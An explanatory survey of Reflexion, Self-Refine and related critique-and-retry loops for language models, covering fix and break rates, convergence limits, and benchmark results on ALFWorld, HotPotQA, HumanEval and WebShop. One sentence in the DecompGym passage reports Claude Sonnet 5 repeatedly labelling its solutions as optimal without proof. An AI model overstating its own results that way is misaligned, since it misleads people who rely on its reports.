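# Reflexion and related methods: language models that criticise and retry their own work

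## How a critique-and-retry loop works

Reflexion and Self-Refine improve a language model's output without retraining it. The model attempts a task, receives a written criticism of the attempt as input, and tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries written lessons from one attempt to the next, while *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model write, criticise and rewrite. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the literature on this sort of verbal feedback has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred. The practical question is when a later attempt improves on the earlier one by enough to justify the extra work.

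### What the model has to work with

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually at random, in proportion to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities are determined by numbers called weights, which are set during training and don't change when the model is used. The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies. The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that the model can take into account at once.

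Because the model's weights are frozen, it retains nothing from a failed attempt unless someone adds it to the next prompt. The added text takes up room and costs money, since providers charge by the token. The model also picks tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer on one try and a right one on the next. A second try may therefore succeed by luck, with no help from the critique.

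### The loop

Write $x$ for the task. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The model reads $x$ and produces a first attempt, $y_0$.
2. A critic reads the task and the current attempt $y_t$ and writes a critique, $c_t$.
3. A stopping rule decides whether $y_t$ is good enough. If so, $y_t$ is the final answer.
4. If not, the model reads $x$, $y_t$ and $c_t$ together and writes a new attempt, $y_{t+1}$. The loop goes back to step 2.

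In an early example from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), a model had to write a function that counts the most common words in a dictionary. The accompanying tests showed that the function should return only the top four, in descending order, but the model missed this. It solved the problem after a person told it to sort the output, reverse the order and return four items. Self-Refine replaces the human critic with the same language model that writes the answer, using a different prompt for each role.

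Methods built on this loop differ mainly in three choices: the source of the feedback, the material carried forward, and the authority to stop.

**Where the feedback comes from.** In unaided correction, which many papers call "intrinsic self-correction", the model critiques its work only by rereading it. Other loops use outside feedback, which can be the result of running tests on a program, a comparison with a known answer, or a score from a verifier (a model or program that judges whether an attempt is correct). Tayal and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-critique to its circularity, since a model that makes an error because of a gap in its knowledge still has that gap when it checks its work. A test failure gives the model new information, although the model can still misread the cause. Known answers are available on benchmarks but rarely in real use, so a loop that relies on them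 shows how much a perfect judge would help. Many papers, including *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, use "self-correction" for loops both with and without outside feedback, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing where the feedback came from.

The next prompt can include the old attempt, the critique, or both, from the latest round only or from every round so far. Including more is not obviously better. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compares two versions of a program-repair loop across GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One passes on only the critique, and the other passes on the full refinement history. The full history did not raise the share of failing programs that recovered, and on one of the harder benchmarks it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points. Extra material can also lead a model to break work that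 was already correct. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that it had written and that passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model.

The simplest stopping rules end the loop after a fixed number of rounds or when the output no longer improves. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both for Self-Refine. The loop can also end when the critic finds nothing left to fix or when a program passes its tests. The choice of rule affects accuracy as well as cost. If the rule can check answers against the truth, the loop stops at the first right answer, so no later round can spoil it. If the model judges its own answers, it may reject a right one and replace it with a wrong one in a later round.

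### Benchmarks and scores

Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

- HumanEval asks for short functions from a plain-language description and checks them with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results.
- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Python Problems, is a larger collection of simple programming tasks, also with tests.
- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in words, 1,319 of them reserved for testing.
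- MATH consists of high-school competition problems; many papers use a 500-problem portion, MATH-500.

For mathematics the score is the share of final answers that match the key. For programs it is usually pass@1, the share of tasks solved by the one program finally submitted. This is the strictest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent programs passes. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, give the standard estimate: if $c$ out of $n$ sampled programs pass, then

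$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A loop that uses the grading tests between attempts is in effect submitting several programs, so Shinn and colleagues hold that its score does not count as pass@1.

### The accounting for one round

Let $a$ be the share of tasks that the model has right before a round. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right. The break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Afterwards the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got mended:

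$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Reitich stresses that this is an identity and requires no assumptions about how models behave. It holds exactly for any set of tasks scored by the same rule before and after.

Suppose a model first answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With $f$ = 20% and $b$ = 5%, a round corrects 80 of the 400 wrong answers and makes 30 of the 600 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. With $f$ = 10% and $b$ = 15%, it corrects 40 answers and makes 90 wrong, so accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

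A round raises accuracy only if $(1-a)f$ exceeds $ab$, so the fix rate must be more than $a/(1-a)$ times the break rate. That multiplier is 1.5 at a starting accuracy of 60%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. It rises because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. In *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 94.8% of GSM8K right in a single attempt, so its fix rate on that benchmark would have to be more than about eighteen times its break rate for another round to raise its accuracy.

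Measured rates support this. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted answers before and after one round of unaided correction on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The last column below is calculated from Zhang's counts using the formula derived in the next part.

| Model and benchmark | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Change (points) | Limit if rates held |
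|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 86.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 64.7% |

The two Llama models correct the same share of their wrong answers. The small one changes right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the large one's rate, but it still gains 25 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Olmo corrects a much smaller share of its errors than the large Llama does, but comes out ahead on the same benchmark because it changes only 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

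The fix rate depends on how often a model notices that an answer is wrong and how often it then finds a right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates the two. On MalAlgoQA, a task with objectively right answers, five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They could clearly tell to some extent which answers were wrong, yet their accuracy barely changed. With guidance from an oracle (a source with access to the truth), the three models with reported results kept at least 97% of their right answers but fixed only 17% to 37% of the wrong ones.

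### Many rounds, and the limit

Suppose now that $f$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. Accuracy stops moving when a round spoils exactly as many answers as it mends, that is, when $ab = (1-a)f$. Solving for $a$ gives the limit:

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the one-round formula also gives the speed of approach:

$$a_{t+1} - a^* = (1-f-b)(a_t - a^*)$$

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and its limit by $1-f-b$. In the first example above, the limit is 20/(20+5), or 80%, and the multiplier is 0.75. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, then 68.75%, then about 71.6%, with a smaller gain each time. In the second example, the limit is 10/(10+15), or 40%, so accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, then 51.25%, and continues towards 40%.

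The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With the rates from the first example, a model that started at 95% would also approach 80%, losing accuracy every round.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where they call $1-b$ the "confidence level" and $f$ the "critique score". They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results in the combinations of eight models and eight datasets that they tested. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B by hand at values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same figure each time. Their prompt repeated the question. When they changed it to "Are you sure?", the limit for that model on GSM8K fell below its starting accuracy, so accuracy declined over the rounds.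 Wang and colleagues derived the same limit in 2026. They predicted the final accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model on five mathematics benchmarks with an average error of 2.88 points.

So the formula works reasonably well for forecasting short, simple loops. But Yang and colleagues directly checked its assumption of constant rates for only one model, and their loop passed on only the latest answer. A loop that accumulates critiques gives the model a different prompt each round, and there is no particular reason to expect its rates to stay constant.

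The success rate can fall with each retry even if the model doesn't change. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the easier errors tend to get fixed first. For example, a model might have 400 wrong answers, 200 of which it has a 40% chance of fixing in each round and 200 of which it cannot fix. The first round fixes 80 of 400, or 20%. The second fixes 48 of the remaining 320, or 15%, and the third fixes about 29 of 272, or under 11%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports a similar pattern in real programs. A failing attempt was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if all of them had failed. The first retry produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed. Among the attempts that never recovered, between 38% and 49% reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts.

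In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but logic errors persisted. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning kept improving across rounds, while the others levelled off early. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. However, their curve starts from the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, so the drop partly reflects the difference between writing a program and repairing one, and does not measure a decline in the fix rate.

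For these reasons, a pair of rates applies only to the procedure and mix of tasks used to measure it, not to the model in general. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw a worked solution by another model, Mistral. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% on the same 500 problems.

### Asking again without a critique

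If the stopping rule is a perfect verifier, the break rate is zero and the formula becomes $a_t = 1-(1-f)^t(1-a_0)$, which tends to 100% for any fix rate $f$ above zero. This rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the critiques help. Discarding them and asking the question afresh until the verifier accepts an answer would give the same kind of curve, with $f$ now being the chance that a fresh answer is right.

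Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times without showing it its earlier attempts. It is the natural baseline for any critique loop, since both use extra tokens and both can reach a correct answer by luck. Where no verifier exists, a majority vote (called "self-consistency" in many papers) selects the most frequent answer. Voting works well for mathematics, where two correct solutions end in the same number, but less well for programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. It also fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

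Whether rethinking an answer or voting over fresh ones works better can depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested both on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a budget of eight answers. On MATH-500, the model scored 75.2% with one attempt, 85.4% with eight rounds of rethinking its previous answer, and 88.4% with a majority vote over eight fresh answers. On GSM8K, it scored 71.1% with one attempt, 90.5% with rethinking, and 81.8% with the vote.

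### Before 2023

The parts of the loop are older than the two methods that made it popular. *Neural Program Synthesis with a Differentiable Fixer* (2020) describes a system that ran a generated program on sample inputs, applied a trained "fixer" network if the outputs were wrong, and repeated this until the program worked or it reached a set number of rounds. A year later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* showed that corrections in ordinary language could serve the same purpose as the fixer, at least when a person wrote them. Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model criticise its own answers against a list of written principles and revise them. Tayal and colleagues name it as the work Self-Refine built on. In the same year, Welleck and others developed learned self-correction, which trains a separate model to improve the first model's output.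 Madaan and colleagues cite that work as typical of the approach they wanted to avoid, because a trained refiner needs data from each domain it works in.

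## Reflexion: written lessons carried from one attempt to the next

Shinn and colleagues released Reflexion in March 2023. They wanted language-model agents, meaning models that take a series of actions in some environment, to learn from failure without retraining. The usual way to learn from failure is reinforcement learning, which needs a great many runs of a task and adjusts the model's weights towards the actions that earned a reward. The reward is often a single number at the end of a long series of actions, so it doesn't show which action was the mistake. Reflexion also uses trial and error, but it doesn't change the weights. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that note in the prompt. Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement learning".

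### Three roles and a short memory

Reflexion divides the work between three components, which the paper calls models, although one of them can be a few lines of ordinary code.

- The **Actor** is a language model that attempts the task.
- The **Evaluator** scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
- The **Self-Reflection** model is a language model that reads the failed attempt, its score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.

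With $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for an attempt, $r_t$ for its score, $c_t$ for the reflection and $m_t$ for the memory, one round is

$$y_t = \text{Actor}(x, m_t), \qquad r_t = \text{Evaluator}(y_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Reflect}(y_t, r_t, m_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \text{the last } \Omega \text{ reflections in } (m_t, c_t)$$

The memory starts empty. The loop ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the allowed attempts run out.

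The cap $\Omega$ is small, usually one to three reflections, because context windows in 2023 were short. The household and question-answering experiments kept three reflections, and the programming experiments kept one. An agent on its fifth attempt at a household task therefore no longer has the reflection from its first.

In the household and question-answering tasks, the Actor starts over rather than editing its previous attempt. In programming, it also sees its previous program and the test results. The Evaluator is a hand-written rule in the household tasks, the answer key in question answering, and a set of tests the model writes in programming. These differences affect what each result shows.

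### The mug and the desk lamp

An example from the paper's appendix shows how the loop works. The agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a bedroom that exists only as text. It opens the drawers one by one and then goes to desk 1, which holds a mug and a desk lamp among other things. It picks up the mug and then plans to look for a lamp, although there is one on the desk in front of it. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the environment returns the message that nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, and writes that it has found one. It tries twice to switch the lamp on, but nothing happens and the attempt fails.

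In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will go there next time. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis was wrong, though. The successful attempt also took the mug first and used the lamp second, the order the reflection blamed. The useful part of the reflection was its note about where the lamp was. So a reflection can help even if it explains the failure incorrectly, and a later success is weak evidence that the explanation was right.

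The note about desk 1 helps only because the environment resets the same room with every object back in its place. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of providing such a fact in the same set of games. Adding the target object's true location to the task raised the success rate of an untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 18.7% to 36.6%. With a false location, the rate was 3.0%.

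### ALFWorld: 130 of 134 household tasks

The bedroom comes from ALFWorld, a collection of text games in which an agent reads a description of a room and issues commands such as "open drawer 6". Shinn and colleagues used 134 games covering six kinds of task, such as finding an object, moving it, or chilling it in the fridge. The Actor was GPT-3 prompted with ReAct, in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions and reads the result of each action.

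ALFWorld reports when a task is complete but gives no signal that an attempt has gone wrong, so the agent needed a rule for giving up. An attempt ended if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. The Reflexion agent then wrote a reflection before the room was reset. The baseline agent followed the same rule and also started again, but without writing a reflection. This is a good design because both agents had the same number of attempts.

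After 12 attempts, the Reflexion agent had completed 130 of the 134 tasks, or 97%. The paper reports a gain of 22 percentage points over the baseline, which implies about 75% for plain retrying. The baseline stopped improving between its sixth and seventh attempts. In many failures, the agent acted for many steps as if it were holding an object when it wasn't. Failures of this general kind remained at 22% in the baseline, while reflections removed almost all of them. Shinn and colleagues add that memory lets an agent spread its search of a cluttered room over several attempts.

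Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *VRL-Bench* and found a much smaller difference. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld games. Every version of the agent shared the same first attempt, which failed in 58 games. By the end, the agent had solved 76.1% of the games with reflections and 74.6% with plain retrying. With reflections it solved 15 games that plain retrying missed, but failed 13 that plain retrying solved.

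Bai and colleagues also tried an agent that kept writing reflections but saw them before only about three-quarters of its later attempts. It finished at 81.3%, the highest of the five versions, but the uncertainty on that score is wide enough that it may have no advantage over always or never showing the reflections. In their logs, agents with reflections exactly repeated their failed actions in 10.9% of later attempts, against 37.6% without them, and no exact repeat succeeded. But most of the changed attempts failed too. This suggests why occasionally withholding the reflections might help, since a reflection that names the wrong cause can keep an agent on the wrong track in every attempt that follows.

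The rerun shows that the 22-point gain depends on more than the method. It doesn't refute the gain, because the two experiments used different models and different numbers of attempts.

### HotPotQA: questions with the answer key in the loop

HotPotQA is a set of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and answering one usually requires combining facts from more than one article. Shinn and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions chosen at random. One type of agent received the relevant passages and reasoned step by step. Another used ReAct to search Wikipedia. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the answer key, and the agent learned only whether they matched. The agent retried a failed question until it answered correctly or had failed three times in a row.

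The paper's headline gain is 20 points, and its appendix gives the results by model. There were 100 questions, so the percentages are also counts, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Model | Baseline | Reflexion | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% | 17 of 40 |
| Passages supplied | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 71% | 14 of 43 |
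| Passages supplied | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | 12 of 32 |
| ReAct with search | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 25 of 70 |
| ReAct with search | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 38% | 12 of 74 |
| ReAct with search | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 12 of 61 |

Shinn and colleagues tested the written reflection with an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They gave the agent the passages and first let it see its previous attempt, then added a reflection on that attempt. The reflection raised the score by a further 8 points.

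These gains need careful reading because the agent retried only the questions that it had got wrong according to the answer key. The break rate was therefore zero, and accuracy could not fall. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the same 100 questions without the key. Accuracy fell from 49% to 43% over two rounds, whereas it had risen to 59% with the key.

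Marking answers against the key also gives the agent information. If a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong identifies the other. One question in the paper's appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has belonged to more bands. The agent answers Doherty and learns that this is wrong. On the next attempt it counts seven bands for each man but still concludes that Craig has belonged to more, and the answer is marked correct.

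The grading can also reject right answers, because it requires an exact match in wording after some tidying of case and punctuation. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a Californian brewery to which the agent answered "Stone Brewing Co". The answer key had "Stone Brewing", so the program marked the answer wrong. The agent then looked for a different brewery, and on its fifth attempt it ran out of actions without answering. That agent used a variant of Reflexion in which several critics debate before one reflection goes into memory, but the problem came from the feedback, which is the same in plain Reflexion.

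Ozer and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with GPT-3.5 and ReAct. Accuracy rose from 32% to 44% over five attempts, a 12-point gain that matches the GPT-3.5 row above. They found that reflections on hard questions tended to restate the earlier misconception and seldom introduced new reasoning.

The reflections account only for the part of such a gain that plain retrying would not have produced. Shinn and colleagues reported in 2023 that none of their baseline agents ever solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first, even though the model chose its tokens partly at random. It isn't clear why. In the rerun by Bai and colleagues, plain retrying recovered 14 of 64 failed questions and raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five attempts. Reflexion was slightly ahead on the second, third and fourth attempts and finished at 49%. If the original baselines had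 recovered questions at the rate seen in the rerun, much of Reflexion's reported advantage would have disappeared.

### Programs and self-written tests

For programming, the model wrote its own tests so its score could still count as pass@1. It produced varied tests with explanations, discarded any that were not valid code, and kept at most six. If a program passed them all, the agent submitted it; otherwise, the model reflected on the failure and rewrote it.

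Shinn and colleagues used Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, translations of some of these tasks into Rust, and a new set of 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. They chose LeetCode problems published after GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised the solutions. The last two columns of the table below show how reliable the tests the model wrote for itself were.

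| Benchmark | GPT-4, one program | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the model's tests | Right, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetCode hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | not reported | not reported |

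The HumanEval result made Reflexion famous, and it has held up in at least one repetition. With GPT-4 and a single retry, Ozer and colleagues got 81.7% without reflection and 89.4% with it. They describe running each program against the benchmark's hidden tests, so their agent may have had better feedback than the original one. The doubling on LeetCode is less impressive because it was an increase from three problems solved to six, out of 40.

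On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than generating a single program without retries. The paper attributes this to false passes, in which a wrong program satisfies every test the model wrote, so the agent stops and submits it. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python.

False passes explain why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but they can't fully explain a loss. If the first program is wrong but passes the model's tests, the agent submits it, just as it would have without the loop. The loop must have turned some correct programs into wrong ones to score below the baseline, unless the baseline run was lucky. In the table, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct. A faulty test could reject a correct program, and the agent could then break the program by rewriting it to pass that test.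 Reflexion gained 4.5 points on MBPP in Rust with about the same rate of false passes, which also suggests that false passes alone don't determine the outcome.

Shinn and colleagues considered false failures the less harmful error because the model might notice the bad test while reflecting and leave its program alone. On MBPP, the model evidently didn't do this often enough. A reflection can also change the task. Ozer and colleagues describe the HumanEval problem "double_the_difference", which is to sum the squares of the odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent concluded in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements, and it rewrote the whole program to do that.

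### Tests and reflections, taken apart

Shinn and colleagues used the 50 hard Rust problems to find out which part of the loop improves performance. They ran one version without the tests and another without the reflections, and compared both with the baseline and the full method.

| Version | Own tests | Reflection | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | no | no | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 26 of 50 (52%) |
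| Tests only | yes | no | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The agent's score rose only when it had both tests and reflections. Without tests, it could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing, and some of the edits did harm. With tests but no reflections, it saw the failures and the Rust compiler's fairly detailed error messages, but its fixes didn't raise the score.

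Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error debugging without a written explanation doesn't work on hard programs. The pattern makes sense, but each version differs from the next by only four problems out of 50. Since the model picks its tokens at random, a second run of the same version could easily differ by two or three problems. The result is a reason to expect that explanations help, but it is weak evidence that retrying without them is useless.

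### Where it failed

Reflexion had no effect on StarChat-beta, a small open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without the method, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues infer that only stronger models can write useful corrections. Some minimum strength does seem necessary, but above it, the gains on HotPotQA don't increase steadily with model strength. The largest gain there, 25 points, was with text-davinci-003, an older model than GPT-4.

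The other failure was on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues gave a Reflexion agent 100 requests and stopped after four attempts because it was doing no better than plain ReAct. Its reflections were not helpful. The researchers argue that an agent on WebShop has to explore by trying different queries, because the shop's search engine handles vague wording badly. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the observations show which actions are possible.

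This result has changed with newer models, though not consistently. Bai and colleagues gave three of these models six attempts at each of 100 WebShop requests, with and without reflections.

| Model | Plain retrying | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

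On MiniWoB, a set of small tasks in a web browser, the differences between Reflexion and plain retrying had the same signs for each model and ranged from one to four points. The comparison gives both agents the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, and writing reflections uses extra tokens. Neither agent did better on every request. On one, plain retrying tried a different product and succeeded on the second attempt, while the Reflexion agent carried forward its account of the failure and was still failing on the sixth. On another, Reflexion succeeded on the third attempt and plain retrying never did.

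The paper lists several other limits. Reflexion is not guaranteed to succeed, and it can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. It depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself, or on someone writing a good rule. The memory is only a sliding window, and Shinn and colleagues suggest replacing it with a searchable database. Some programs are also hard to test with fixed inputs and outputs, such as those that behave randomly, call outside services, depend on the hardware or run several processes at once.

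### The three benchmarks in 2026

ALFWorld is nearly saturated as a test of agents. Current methods use reinforcement learning to train the agent on the benchmark's training games. Chen and Chen report that a trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 91.8% in a single attempt. The best methods in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reach about 93%, which the paper describes as approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

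Chen and Chen also showed that a simple script can solve nearly all of the benchmark. Their script visits the places in a room in a fixed order, based on where the target type of object usually was in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. When it finds the target, it runs a fixed sequence of actions for that kind of task. The script solved all 134 games in the benchmark's standard "unseen" set, in fewer than ten steps on average, and 138 of the 140 in its "seen" set. A 97% score over 12 attempts was striking for GPT-3 in 2023, but it isn't evidence that an agent needs much understanding of a household, or even of its own mistakes. The trained agents share a weakness with the agent in the mug example. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", most of them hardly changed what they did next.

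Small models without this training still do poorly on ALFWorld. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-9B with ReAct solved 20.1% and 14.9% of the games on the first attempt, and both solved 24.6% within five. Reflexion now appears mostly as a baseline in such comparisons. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) quotes Reflexion scores of 21.8% and 42.7% on ALFWorld, and 21.9% and 28.8% on WebShop, for two Qwen2.5 models.

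WebShop leaves more room for improvement, and like ALFWorld it is now used to train agents as well as test them. HotPotQA has become one of several sources of questions. *My FAULT* (2026), which trains agents to diagnose their own failures, uses it with six other question sets.

### Reflexion in the agents of 2026

The loop has become a standard part of agent design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, presents it as a basic pattern, with the same three roles and a memory of lessons. The guide compares the 91% on HumanEval with a baseline of 67%, while the original paper compared it with 80%, so the reported gain rises from 11 percentage points to 24.

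*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for current coding agents to retry after a failure. It tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on writing programs for 81 optimisation problems of moderate size, using a prescribed method that splits each problem into smaller ones. Each program had to finish within 60 seconds, use the prescribed method, and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate language model read the code to check the method. After a failure, one version of the agent started afresh. The other had the same model diagnose the failure and write advice, then retried with access to the advice and the old program.

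GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 81 problems on the first attempt, so they had nothing to reflect on. Across the 12 models, 119 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of these failures, and one fresh attempt fixed 67. With up to ten attempts, reflection fixed 117 and fresh attempts fixed 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed and fixed only seven more failures.

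Reflection worked best when the feedback identified a specific fault. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had rejected a program for its method and explained why, but in only 25 of 64 when the feedback said just that the result was not good enough. Much of the advantage came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which kept labelling its solutions as optimal without proving it. When Cheng and colleagues counted those programs as passes, the lead after one retry shrank from 27 problems to 8. The reflecting agent also had its old program to work from, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the program from that of the advice.

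Reflexion helps less when feedback is vague or the task is short. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, built a Reflexion agent to control household devices. Like the original, it kept three reflections in memory, but it wrote them during an attempt, whenever its Evaluator detected confusion or a repeated error. On requests involving several devices, five of the six models tested scored lower with the agent than with no agent loop. On 25 problems that involved recovering from faults such as power cuts, three models scored higher with the agent and three scored lower, but all the differences were within the margin of error.

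Developers have also become stricter about what a reflection may contain. The memory prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) tells the model to name the condition under which an action failed. It explains that the next attempt will take the words literally, so a bare "X does not work" would rule out X everywhere. It also tells the model not to conclude that an object doesn't exist just because a search didn't find it. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses Reflexion as a two-attempt baseline on physics puzzles, asks for reflections that give concrete coordinates, distances or collisions and don't repeat earlier lessons.

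Evidence suggests that this care is worthwhile. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents were significantly better at avoiding a repeat of a failure when their reflection had noticed the failure, found the step where it occurred and explained it correctly. Finding the right step without correctly explaining the failure was not enough, and may even have misled the next attempt.

Some researchers now use reflections to train models, abandoning Reflexion's original aim of leaving the weights unchanged. In *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes up to three short instructions after each attempt. When a group of attempts at the same task contains both successes and failures, the model combines their instructions into a list of things to do and avoid, which then guides its training.

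## Self-Refine: one model writes, criticises and rewrites

Reflexion needs some sign that an attempt has failed, such as a failing test or a mismatch with the answer key. Many everyday tasks, such as replying in a conversation, have no test or answer key. Madaan and colleagues released Self-Refine with such tasks in mind in March 2023, the same month as Reflexion. In its standard form, Self-Refine uses no outside feedback.

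### Three prompts for one model

The model, $M$, gets a separate prompt, $p$, for each of its three roles:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{write}}, x), \qquad c_t = M(p_{\text{criticise}}, x, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{rewrite}}, x, y_0, c_0, \ldots, y_t, c_t)$$

The model writes each critique using only the task and the latest attempt. It then rewrites using every attempt and critique so far, so that it can avoid repeating earlier mistakes.

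Most of the prompts contain a few worked examples for the model to imitate. Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques that identify particular words or lines and propose a concrete change. In one case the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. It then criticised the program as slow because of the loop and proposed the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it used in its rewrite.

The loop usually runs for at most four rounds, and each task can have its own rule for stopping earlier. When the task is to reverse a review's sentiment, for example, the loop stops once the review reaches the target sentiment. Self-Refine normally returns the last attempt. For acronyms and dialogue, it returns the attempt that scored highest in the model's own critiques. In dialogue, the first attempt is excluded from this choice, so the loop always returns a revision, even if the first reply was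 better.

### One round: a reply about table tennis

In an example from the dialogue task, a person says they are very interested in playing table tennis. The model's first reply is friendly but has little content. It says that table tennis sounds fun, that the speaker isn't very good at it, and that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active.

The critique scores this reply from one to three on each of ten qualities and explains each score in a sentence. The reply gets three each for being relevant, consistent, safe and fluent, two each for being engaging and for understanding the user, and one each for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific, for a total of 20 out of 30. The main complaint is that the reply contains nothing about table tennis or how to play it.

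The model then rewrites the reply using the critique. The new version recommends beginners' tutorials on YouTube and asks whether the user has ever tried the sport. It is more informative, although the question is slightly odd, since the user has just brought the sport up.

### Seven tasks and their judges

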